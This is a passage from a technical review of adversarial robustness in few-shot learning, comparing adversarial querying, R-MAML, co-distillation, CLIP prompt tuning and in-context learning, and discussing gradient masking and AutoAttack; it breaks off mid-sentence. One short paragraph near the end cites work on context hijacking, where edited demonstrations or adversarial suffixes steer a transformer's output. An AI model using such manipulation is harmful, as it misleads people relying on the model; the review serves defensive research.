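
Adversarial querying is more robust than ordinary adversarial training in every case, by 4 to 11 points. A weak test attack doesn't explain the lead, because when Goldblum and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random starting points, R2-D2 still had 30.31% robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with adversarial querying, compared with 19.75% with ordinary adversarial training. With one label per class, the lead on that benchmark is hard to interpret because all six models score between 16% and 21%.

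The clean accuracies cast doubt on the comparison. Ordinary adversarial training reduced R2-D2's clean accuracy from 73.02% to 39.13%, a much larger drop than the eight points that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Of the predictions that were correct on clean images, 65% stayed correct under attack after ordinary adversarial training and 54% after adversarial querying, so the adversarially queried R2-D2's lead on Mini-ImageNet comes from better classification of clean images. Goldblum and colleagues did not search for good training settings. For ordinary adversarial training, they also attached each head to a backbone that had not trained with it, while adversarial querying trains the two together.

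### The case for ordinary training

Subramanya and Pirsiavash compared the methods on five larger backbones, again with 25 labels on Mini-ImageNet.

| Backbone | Adversarial querying | Ordinary training, linear head | Ordinary training, calibrated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.32 / 32.18 | 61.35 / 30.63 | 61.30 / 33.41 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11 / 33.62 | 62.93 / 30.52 | 63.60 / 36.06 |
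| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41 / 33.62 | 72.11 / 32.29 | 70.13 / 35.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.65 / 17.77 | 57.45 / 27.89 | 58.59 / 32.24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.97 / 16.69 | 59.84 / 27.11 | 60.92 / 33.87 |

With calibrated centroids, which borrow from similar base classes, ordinary adversarial training gives more robust models on every backbone. With a plain linear head, adversarial querying leads by one to three points on the three ResNets but trails by ten points on the DenseNets. The DenseNets' clean accuracy under adversarial querying is normal, so the training seems to have failed only at making them robust. Subramanya and Pirsiavash report difficulty scaling up meta-learning with PGD attacks, so their DenseNet results may reflect poor tuning. However, being hard to tune also makes a method a worse choice for developers.

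Their ordinary backbones had the further help of weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the developer keeps a second copy θ′ and after each update sets

$$\theta'\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta$$

The copy is a running average in which the last 700 or so updates carry half the weight. Averaging smooths out changes that suited only one batch of images, and the copy replaces θ in the finished model.

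On ResNet-18, the linear head had 27.96% robust accuracy without weight averaging and 30.63% with it. Calibrated centroids had 30.42% without averaging and 33.41% with it. Averaging and calibrated centroids each add about three points, and ordinary training needs both to exceed the 32.18% of adversarial querying. Subramanya and Pirsiavash describe averaging as a step in their own method. If the adversarial-querying model was trained without it, the same three-point gain would put that model ahead again. A fair comparison would use the same averaging and the same head for both backbones.

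In the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, the head matters about as much as the kind of training. With adversarial querying and one backbone architecture, robust accuracy on five-shot Mini-ImageNet was 31.52% with R2-D2's ridge regression, 28.39% with ProtoNet's class averages and 24.68% with MetaOptNet's support vector machine. This seven-point range is wider than the six-point gap between R2-D2's two kinds of training. Without attacks in training, ridge regression and the support vector machine had almost the same clean accuracy on that architecture, so a developer could not have predicted their difference in robustness from clean tests.

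The two methods take similar amounts of time to train. On WideResNet-28-10, adversarial querying took 1.7 hours per epoch for 60 epochs, or about 100 hours. Ordinary adversarial training took 0.36 hours per epoch for 250 epochs, or 90 hours. Ordinary training has a more practical advantage in that one backbone works for tasks of any size, whereas Dong and colleagues point out that meta-learning needs separate models for one-shot and five-shot tasks.

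Dong and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of ordinary training. With a ResNet-12 and 25 labels on Mini-ImageNet, ordinary training reached 60.65% clean and 47.41% robust accuracy, against 64.47% and 30.80% for adversarial querying. The three papers' best robust accuracies for adversarial querying on their smaller backbones range only from 30.80% to 32.18%, while their best for ordinary training range from 25.33% to 47.41%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to come from how each team carried out ordinary training, although none of these experiments isolates the effects of their different architectures and settings.

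Dong, Koniusz and colleagues provide a closer match in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (2024). They trained the same backbones either on small tasks or on all base classes (ordinary training), then tested them on CIFAR-FS with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD-20. With 25 labels, a ResNet-18 had 68.57% clean and 45.65% robust accuracy after training on small tasks, and 66.15% and 48.81% after ordinary training. The larger ResNet-34 had 72.44% and 49.85% after training on small tasks, and 69.92% and 53.61% after ordinary training. Ordinary training thus gave about 2.5 points less clean accuracy and three to four points more robust accuracy. This is the best evidence for ordinary training, although Subramanya and Pirsiavash saw the reverse pattern with their linear head on ResNet-18.

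### Robust MAML and unlabelled images

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) developed R-MAML, a robust version of MAML, in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. Like Goldblum and colleagues, they found that they could adapt on clean images and attack images only in the outer loop. They also developed two variants that add unlabelled images to the base-class training. One uses the TRADES loss, whose second term needs no label because it compares predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. The other uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images.

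Subramanya and Pirsiavash compared these variants with their own method on CIFAR-FS, using a four-layer network and R-MAML's attack settings. Those settings limit perturbations to only 2/255, so the results can't be compared directly with those at 8/255.

| Method | 5 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAML | 39.76 / 26.15 | 57.18 / 32.62 |
| R-MAML, unlabelled images with TRADES | 40.59 / 28.06 | 57.62 / 34.76 |
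| R-MAML, unlabelled images with contrastive learning | 41.25 / 29.33 | 57.95 / 35.30 |
| Ordinary training, linear head | 41.12 / 25.65 | 56.20 / 34.73 |
| Ordinary training, calibrated centroids | 41.81 / 28.22 | 53.52 / 39.09 |

Contrastive learning on unlabelled images adds about three points of robust accuracy in both columns. With five labels, it makes R-MAML slightly more robust than calibrated centroids, which used no unlabelled images. With 25 labels, the centroids have almost four points more robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

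At 8/255, R-MAML does well against PGD-20 but much worse against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With a ResNet-12 and 25 labels on Mini-ImageNet, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues report 45.78% accuracy for R-MAML under PGD-20, close to the 47.41% for ordinary training. Under AutoAttack, R-MAML drops to 36.12%, while the feature-level method that Dong and colleagues built on ordinary training falls only from 50.71% to 47.59%.

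### Moving to another dataset

A network trained on thousands of tasks from one collection may learn to do well only on tasks from that collection. Dong and colleagues checked for this by training each meta-learner on either Mini-ImageNet or CIFAR-FS and testing it on both. The table gives clean and robust accuracy with 25 labels.

| Test dataset | Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
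|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Adversarial querying | 65.78 / 44.01 | 61.05 / 37.33 |
| CIFAR-FS | R-MAML | 65.61 / 34.77 | 45.34 / 14.99 |
| Mini-ImageNet | Adversarial querying | 64.47 / 30.80 | 52.91 / 18.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | R-MAML | 62.75 / 45.78 | 36.60 / 25.83 |

R-MAML loses 20 points of robust accuracy in each direction, and on CIFAR-FS it scores lower than it would by always giving the same answer. Its clean accuracy falls by 20 and 26 points, so it has trouble with the new images even without an attacker, possibly because it adapts every weight from starting values suited to updates on the kind of image it trained on.

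Dong and colleagues attribute both meta-learners' losses to overfitting to the source classes. The case against adversarial querying is weaker than it looks, because on Mini-ImageNet it loses 12 percentage points, while ordinary training with reweighted attacks loses about 13, from just over 48% to 35.11%. Ordinary training ends up far ahead mainly because it started far ahead. However, adversarial querying loses a larger share of its starting figure (39% against about 28%). For the beetles, robustness after transfer matters most, so these results favour ordinary training.

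The later paper by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues weakens the evidence for another cross-dataset result. Dong and colleagues had reported that their small classifier of clean and attacked features raised robust accuracy across datasets by more than five points with 25 labels. In the later paper's tests across the same datasets, their method scored 45.17% on CIFAR-FS and 33.19% on Mini-ImageNet, slightly below the original figures without the small classifier. The gain did not reappear, though the settings may have differed.

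### Combining both kinds of training

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues train two copies of a network side by side. The similarity learner trains on small tasks, comparing queries with the average features of each class. The class learner sorts the same query images into all the base classes. Co-distillation merges their weights, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$, into a third set after every step:

$$\theta_u\leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_u+0.01\left[\tfrac12\theta_s+\tfrac12\theta_c\right]$$

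Averaging two networks usually works poorly if their weights have become very different, so the method copies the merged weights back into both learners every ten steps from epoch 40 of 50. On a new task, the developer keeps only the merged backbone and fits a logistic regression to the clean support images.

Two further parts keep the learners compatible. Attacks on both learners start from a shared perturbation for each class, which pushes that class's images away from their average features, instead of from random noise. Training also slows the learner that resists attacks better, so that it doesn't dominate. If attacks change the other learner's predictions κ times as much, its learning rate is multiplied by

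$$1-\tanh\left(0.5\log\kappa\right)$$

For κ = 2, that is a reduction of one third.

The ablation on CIFAR-FS, with a ResNet-12 and 25 labels, adds the parts in turn.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class learner alone | 60.22% | 46.95% | 45.84% |
| Co-distillation | 68.12% | 55.14% | 53.07% |
| Co-distillation and shared starting perturbations | 73.17% | 58.99% | 55.72% |
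| Co-distillation and adjusted learning rates | 71.46% | 60.24% | 56.20% |
| All parts | 74.83% | 61.61% | 58.76% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 13 points, but clean accuracy rises by almost 15. The share of correct predictions that survive the attack rises only from 76% to 79%.

Some of the gain comes from the merged weights being a running average, rather than from mixing the two kinds of training. Two merged class learners reached 51.17% under AutoAttack, five points more than one alone, and two merged similarity learners reached 46.33%. The mixed pair reached 58.76%, well above both, so the backbone does seem to learn different things from the two kinds of training. Extra size doesn't explain the mixed pair's higher accuracy, since a single ResNet-34 has more weights than the two ResNet-12s together and reached at most 53.61%.

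How the learners are combined also affects robustness. Concatenating their features gave 72.06% clean accuracy but only 32.83% under AutoAttack, probably because an attacker can change the new head's prediction through whichever set of features is easier to perturb. Robust accuracy fell by two points when Dong, Koniusz and colleagues added support images to the class learner's training.

The advantage shrinks when the new classes are less like the base classes. FC100 divides CIFAR-100 by broad category, so related classes stay on the same side of the split. With 25 labels, co-distillation beat Dong and colleagues' earlier method under PGD-20 by three points on FC100 and nine on CIFAR-FS. Across datasets, co-distillation's 53.42% on CIFAR-FS and 39.19% on Mini-ImageNet are close to the results Dong and colleagues originally reported for theirs.

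On Mini-ImageNet, co-distillation took 16.9 hours to train, compared with 15.6 for R-MAML and 10.7 for the earlier method. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack in training cut co-distillation's time to 5.3 hours and lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points with 25 labels.

### Larger and newer models

More recent work addresses related problems. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses MAML to train a classifier of radio signals to adapt quickly to new attacks, rather than to new classes. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Learning What Not to Learn* both test the robustness of models that link images with text, using 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Their few-shot experiments compare ways of tuning prompts (small learned inputs that steer a model), so they don't show whether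 training on small tasks would help a large vision transformer. For the largest convolutional networks in the dispute, whether small-task training is better still depends on the head and on how carefully the ordinary baseline is set up.

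## What changes when large models are adapted with prompts or examples?

The methods so far build the head for a new task mainly from that task's labelled images. CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million images with their captions, can build a head from the class names instead. It can sort beetles without any labelled photographs of them, so its robustness in that setting is a baseline for measuring what labelled examples add.

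### A classifier made from words

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector *z*, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Pre-training brought the vectors of each image and its own caption together and pushed mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stag beetle", and compares the sentence's vector $t_i$ with the photograph's:

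$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(z,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 for two species give the first a probability of 95%. An attack that lowers the first similarity and raises the second by 0.02 each reduces that probability to 27%.

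The vectors $t_i$ act as the weights of a linear head. Prompt learning adjusts them indirectly. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, keeps the class name, and leaves both encoders frozen. A prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each has 8,192 weights, however many classes there are. A linear head on 512 features would have 512,000 weights for ImageNet but only 2,560 for five beetle species, so a prompt doesn't always have fewer weights to train. Its advantage is that the text encoder has already learned something about the class names.

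### Encoders with and without robustness

Ordinary CLIP is about as easy to attack as any other naturally trained network. Two well-known methods make its image encoder robust before it is adapted to a target task. TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the encoder on attacked ImageNet images so that each one still matches the sentence for its class. FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) needs no labels. It attacks each image to move its vector as far as possible from the clean image's vector, and trains the encoder to bring the two back together.

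A more recent method, AdvFLYP, comes from Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They fine-tuned the encoder on a million images and captions from the web, using the kind of loss that CLIP's own pre-training used. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the formula above gives to image *i*'s own caption among the *N* captions in a batch, and let $b_i$ be the probability it gives to caption *i*'s own image among the *N* images. The loss is

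$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\log(a_ib_i)$$

The attack perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss, and training updates the image encoder to lower it. The full version adds one penalty to limit how far an attacked image's features move and another to limit how far its predictions move.

The table gives averages over 14 datasets in the zero-shot setting, which uses no labelled target images. All the encoders have the same architecture, and the robust ones were trained against attacks with a budget of 1/255.

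| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy by about three points and left robust accuracy unchanged, while the prediction penalty alone raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points. *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* reports a similar split between the effects of feature and prediction penalties in a far smaller network.

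None of these encoders withstands attacks much larger than those it was trained on. At 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.49% for TeCoA and about 4% for both versions of AdvFLYP. The averages also combine very different results across datasets. On satellite photographs at 1/255, full AdvFLYP reached 11.46% and TeCoA 13.11%, whereas both exceeded 70% on STL10's everyday objects. AdvFLYP is the better starting point on average, but a developer working with unusual images would have to test both.

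### Training a prompt on attacked images

Adversarial prompt tuning trains the prompt on attacked target images. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) found in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* that a prompt's wording affects how well both attacks and defences work. Their method, APT, learns the wording through ordinary adversarial training that updates only the prompt's trainable vectors. They report that a single learned word (512 weights) raised accuracy by an average of 13 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by an average of 8.5 points over hand-written prompts. Their best setting raised accuracy by 26.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.7.

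APT leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an attack can move an image's vector as far as before. APT can only improve the placement of the class vectors. A linear probe trained on attacked images has the same limitation, and it gained nothing with five labels and had 0.0% robust accuracy on a naturally trained backbone. APT is therefore unlikely to make ordinary CLIP much more robust.

FAP, which Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, also adds trainable vectors to the image encoder's input. They can change how the encoder processes a photograph, so FAP could in principle add robustness to ordinary CLIP, the model for which Zhou and colleagues describe it. A linear map turns the image prompts into the text prompts, which keeps the two in step. For a clean image *x* and an attacked one $\tilde x$ with vectors *z* and $\tilde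 z$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p(x),y)+\lambda\,\big(1+\cos(z,\tilde z)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

The loss includes a clean term because a few attacked images may not be enough to learn both the task and robustness, particularly if the target images look unlike CLIP's pre-training data. The other term encourages equal predictions but different features for the clean and attacked versions of an image. If the predictions differ by 0.1, the penalty before weighting is 0.19 when the feature vectors have a similarity of 0.9, and 0.12 when the similarity is 0.2. Both goals can be met because the vectors for five classes have only four independent differences, so the other 508 of the 512 directions can hold information about the attack without changing any prediction. Dong and colleagues also wanted their backbone's features to retain information about the attack.

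Zhou and colleagues report that FAP matches the best earlier zero-shot robustness with 1% of the training data. That 1% is still 16,000 ImageNet labels, and the tests use other datasets, so the result isn't evidence about few-shot learning of the kind in the beetle task.

A single prompt may also be too rigid to suit every attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, found that learning several prompts improved robustness more than learning one longer prompt.

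### Decoys and orthogonal prompts

*Learning What Not to Learn* describes a new way for prompt tuning to fail. During APT training on some classes of a dataset, the loss on attacked test images of those classes stayed level, but the loss on attacked images of other classes rose. A developer who tested only new images of the training classes would catch ordinary robust overfitting but miss this failure.

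The paper attributes this to the prompt learning shortcuts, and illustrates it with two features. Images of one base class lie around (1.5, 3) and those of the other around (−1.5, −3). The second feature separates them more widely, so training favours it. In the new classes the second feature is reversed, so the first class lies around (1.5, −3). A classifier with weights (1.5, 3) gives that point a score of 2.25 − 9 = −6.75 and misclassifies it even without an attack, while a classifier that uses only the first feature still gets it right.

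The paper's method, ADAPT, trains a target prompt alongside a small pool of decoy prompts. The decoys are meant to absorb the shortcuts. A decoy with class vectors $t_d$ minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde x,t_d,y)+\alpha\cos(t_d,t_H)$$

where $t_H$ stands for the class vectors of the hand-written prompt. The decoy has to classify attacked images correctly while moving away from the ordinary meaning of the class names. The target prompt, with vectors *t*, minimises

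$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde x,t,y)+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_d)$$

The β term keeps it close to the hand-written prompt. The λ term is lowest when $\bar t$ and $\bar t_d$, the averages of the target's and the decoy's class vectors, are orthogonal. The developer discards the decoys after training.

However, a classifier can still rely on the shortcut when the average of its class vectors is orthogonal to it. Suppose the shortcut is the second of two directions, and two classes have the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Their average has no component along the shortcut, so the λ term is zero. But the prediction depends only on the difference between the vectors, which lies entirely along the shortcut. The term can therefore help only indirectly, through the prompt that all the classes share.

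The λ term does seem to help. With 16 images per base class, removing it lowered robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 13.16%. Removing the β term lowered accuracy more, to 12.54%, so staying near the hand-written prompt matters at least as much. Removing the pool of decoys gave 14.75%, which is puzzling because the decoys influence the target prompt only through the λ term, so removing either should have the same effect. Perhaps one decoy remained in that run, or differences of a point or two can arise by chance.

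The paper also proves that the tuned prompt's error on new classes is at most ζ if

$$\gamma>2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}+2B\varepsilon_U$$

Here γ is a margin that the hand-written prompt achieves on all but a share ζ of new images, using only the part of their features that isn't a shortcut. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the largest distance between any class vector and its hand-written counterpart, $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest part of any class vector that lies along shortcuts, and *B* limits the shortcut part of an image's features. The proof assumes that the hand-written vectors contain no shortcuts, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}$ and $\varepsilon_U$ are both zero for them, and the hand-written prompt has the same guarantee without any training. The theorem gives conditions under which tuning preserves robustness on new classes, but no reason to expect tuning to improve it.

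### How much comes from the encoder?

All the prompt-tuning figures from this paper start from an already robust encoder, TeCoA's unless stated otherwise. Its few-shot tests use 11 datasets, 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class, and a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. It combines clean accuracy *A* and robust accuracy *R* in their harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

*H* depends mostly on the smaller number, so a method can't score well by raising clean accuracy alone. The key comparison is with the same encoder using a hand-written prompt and no labels. ADAPT-M is a version of ADAPT that also adds prompts to the image encoder, as FAP does.

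| Method | No labels | 1 image per class | 4 images per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 16.34% | – | – | – |
| APT | – | 17.40% | 21.91% | 29.02% |
| FAP | – | 19.55% | 22.77% | 28.39% |
| ADAPT | – | 19.04% | 23.37% | 29.53% |
| ADAPT-M | – | 19.96% | 24.78% | 30.11% |

The choice of method changes the score by at most 3 points at any number of labels, while going from 1 to 16 images per class adds 9 to 12 points. With one image per class, APT's clean accuracy was 33.20%, below the hand-written prompt's 33.67%, and its robust accuracy was only about one point higher than the prompt's.

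The next table splits ADAPT-M's score into its parts. The robust figures for 4 and 16 images are calculated from the score and the clean accuracy.

| Labelled images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hand-written prompt) | 33.67% | 10.79% | 32% |
| 1 | 38.06% | 13.53% | 36% |
| 4 | about 45% | about 17% | 38% |
| 16 | about 51% | about 21% | 42% |

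Before seeing any labels, the model already had four-fifths of the robust accuracy it reached with one labelled image per class, and about half of what it reached with 16. If the share of correct predictions that survive an attack had stayed at 32%, better clean accuracy alone would have raised robust accuracy to about 16% with 16 images per class. So roughly half of the ten-point gain comes from recognising more images correctly, and the rest from making correct predictions harder for an attack to change.

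This division probably understates the encoder's contribution. The control measures how robust the encoder is without examples, but not how robust the examples would make an encoder that started with no robustness. Testing that would require the same prompt tuning on ordinary CLIP at the same budget. If its robustness stayed near zero, as it did for linear probes on natural backbones, the gain attributed to the examples would also depend on the robust encoder.

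The share of robustness that comes from the examples also varies between datasets. On ImageNet, 16 images per class raised robust accuracy only from 10.14% to 12.22%. TeCoA had already been trained on attacked images of the same classes, so its "zero-shot" figure on ImageNet depends on more than a million labels. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, the hand-written prompt had 0.99% robust accuracy, and ADAPT-M reached 3.52% with one image per class and 7.18% with 16. Nearly all of that robustness came from the examples, but it was still very low. Results for beetle species with unfamiliar names could easily be similar to those for the cars.

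The most encouraging result is on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten classes. The paper trained on some of these classes with 16 images each. If it used half, the task had five classes and 80 labels, which is close to the beetle problem. The hand-written prompt had 48.19% clean and 23.48% robust accuracy, while APT reached 81.76% and 54.81%. A robust encoder and a few dozen labels can evidently work well when the classes look distinct, even if the images are unlike ImageNet's.

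A better encoder can raise robust accuracy more than labelled examples do. Without labels, a larger TeCoA encoder, ViT-L/14, had 35.48% robust accuracy on base classes, averaged over the ten datasets other than ImageNet. The smaller encoder reached 27.48% over all 11 datasets after ADAPT tuned it on 16 images per class. With the same tuning, the larger encoder reached 61.22%.

### Classes that the prompt never saw

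A developer could also learn a prompt from classes with plenty of images and apply it to beetles by inserting the new class names. The same paper tested this by training on 16 images from each base class of a dataset and testing on the remaining classes. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255, both averaged over 11 datasets.

| Method | Base classes (16 images each) | New classes (none) |
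|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 44.51 / 14.62 | 42.16 / 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 / 27.40 | 30.13 / 10.96 |
| FAP | 58.00 / 27.96 | 39.77 / 16.17 |
| ADAPT | 60.04 / 27.48 | 38.98 / 15.65 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82 / 28.52 | 41.39 / 17.76 |

Tuning nearly doubles robust accuracy on the base classes, but hardly any of the gain carries over to the new ones. On the new classes, APT loses a third of the untouched encoder's robustness. ADAPT recovers most of that loss, scoring 4.69 points above APT but half a point below the hand-written prompt. Only ADAPT-M clearly beats the hand-written prompt, by 1.62 points. At a budget of 1/255, ADAPT-M's lead over the hand-written prompt was larger (45.89% against 41.64%), and ADAPT again scored below the prompt, at 38.03%.

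Stronger attacks narrow the lead at 4/255. On new classes from the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ADAPT-M's robust accuracy was 10% higher than the untouched encoder's under PGD (16.45% against 14.90%) and 5% higher under AutoAttack (13.79% against 13.18%). FAP fell below the untouched encoder under AutoAttack. (The paper seems to have divided the ten-dataset totals by 11, which makes all these averages too low but doesn't affect the comparison.)

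ADAPT-M's advantage was larger with a FARE encoder. It raised robust accuracy on new classes from 20.95% with the hand-written prompt to 25.74%, while APT lowered it to 13.49%. If a beetle collection has no labels, the hand-written prompt is hard to beat, and a developer who compares new prompts only with one another could miss that.

### Learning from examples without changing any weights

Some models can adapt to a task from labelled examples placed in their input. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are called demonstrations. The model's weights stay the same across tasks, so any robustness must come from pre-training and from what the model computes from the demonstrations.

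Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that robustness can transfer this way in an idealised setting. The model is a transformer with the usual non-linear step in its attention removed. Each task has two classes, and its inputs are

$$x=y\,Ua,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The label *y* is +1 or −1, and *U* is a random rotation that differs between tasks. The mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for every task, so the model can learn how strong and how noisy the features are during pre-training, and it needs the demonstrations only to learn the features' directions. The attacker changes the query but not the demonstrations, and the change must be shorter than μ.

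In the task's own coordinates, the most robust classifier possible has the weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|w\|_2=\text{the budget}$$

A budget of zero gives τ = 0 and the best classifier for clean inputs. τ can matter a lot, as the earlier example with synthetic features shows. Its class averages were (2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2), and its standard deviations were 2 and 0.1. The best clean weights are (0.5, 20), and an attack of length 0.5 raised their error from 1.3% to 99%. A budget of 0.5 gives a τ of about 1.19 and weights of (0.385, 0.167), which lower the error under attack to 22% but raise the clean error to 15%. No classifier can have a lower error under that attack, so this loss of clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

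The transformer finds such weights layer by layer. With unlimited demonstrations and a simple choice of parameters, one layer gives weights proportional to μ, the average of label times input, which is also how the simplest learner in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model used its examples. A second layer gives

$$2\xi\mu+\xi^2(\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top)\mu$$

where ξ is a trainable number. This mixes μ with Σμ, and in the example the robust weights are also such a mixture, 0.835μ − 0.161Σμ. More complicated data may need more layers. The theorem asks for at least *r*, the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that carry signal.

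After adversarial pre-training on *T* tasks with *N* clean demonstrations each, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

Natural pre-training doesn't achieve this. If *r* is at least 2, a gap remains even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, because the model learns the clean weights. In the example, the gap would be about 77 points.

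Kumano also proved that robust prediction still needs more labelled demonstrations than clean prediction, by a factor proportional to √*d* for the same excess error, where *d* is the number of input values. The constant in the bound may also depend on *d*, so the 1/*N* bound doesn't guarantee a small error with 25 photographs. The main synthetic experiment, in which a ten-layer model came close to the lowest possible error, used 40,000 tasks with 100,000 demonstrations each.

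Kumano then tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks whose classes had not appeared in pre-training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, so 52.8% is barely better than chance. The experiment compares two kinds of pre-training, not different numbers of labels, and it doesn't show how a large commercial model would behave.

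### When the input is text

In-context learning is most familiar from language models, which are attacked differently from image models. An image attack can shift every pixel by a small amount, such as 4/255, but a text attack has to replace, add or delete whole characters or words. The attacker is limited either to a certain number of edits or to edits that preserve the meaning. Robust accuracy under word substitution therefore can't be compared with robust accuracy under PGD, and a model that resists one kind of attack may still fail against the other.

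An attacker can also edit the demonstrations and leave the query clean, which is called context hijacking. Anwar and colleagues (2025), cited by Kumano, showed that such edits can make a transformer output any value the attacker chooses. Li and colleagues (2025) found that deeper transformers resist context hijacking better, and Fu and colleagues (2025) showed that training against short adversarial suffixes can also protect against longer ones. Kumano's guarantee assumes clean demonstrations, so it doesn't cover this form of poisoning. Resistance to hijacking, in turn, wouldn't show that a model prompted with a few labelled sentences can handle a reworded query.

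## How can a claim of few-shot robustness be tested?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a particular attack failed. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and robust accuracy alone doesn't show which. In few-shot learning, it also depends on which classes and support images the researchers sampled.

### When the gradient disappears

PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, so it can fail under gradient masking, when the gradient is not useful to an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This is why Shafahi and colleagues' frozen natural ImageNet backbone seemed to become more robust as its head got deeper. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.00% with a linear head, but 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61% with one, two, three and five hidden layers. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack brought accuracy back to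 0.00%. They trained these heads on CIFAR-100, apparently on all 50,000 images, so this isn't a few-shot result.

The two attacks use different losses. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for an image *x* with true label *y* is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for class *i* and $p_i$ is its probability for that class. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is tiny. A tiny gradient does no harm by itself, because PGD uses only its sign, but rounding can make it exactly zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the correct score exceeds the others by about 18, which makes the first term zero. When the gap reaches about 100, the other terms are zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow.

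Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

A head trained on few labels is especially prone to this. Once it classifies every training image correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the scores. For example, if there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 2, multiplying both scores by ten increases the difference to 20 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to about 0.000000002. The loss limits this scaling only when some training images are misclassified, because larger scores increase the loss on those images. Shafahi and colleagues'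 linear head couldn't fit all of CIFAR-100, but with 2,048 features and only 25 photographs, a linear head can usually fit every label.

Saturation isn't inevitable, though. Goldblum and colleagues used a PGD-20 attack that reduced the accuracy of three natural few-shot learners to 0.00%, so the attack clearly had a usable gradient.

The CW attack raises $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This difference contains no probabilities, so it doesn't flatten when the model is confident. However, PGD is sometimes stronger. For the robust ImageNet backbone with a linear head trained on all of CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 22.66% accuracy under PGD-20 and 26.01% under CW-20. A careful evaluator runs both attacks and counts an image as robust only if both fail.

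### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to apply that rule with four attacks and no manual tuning:

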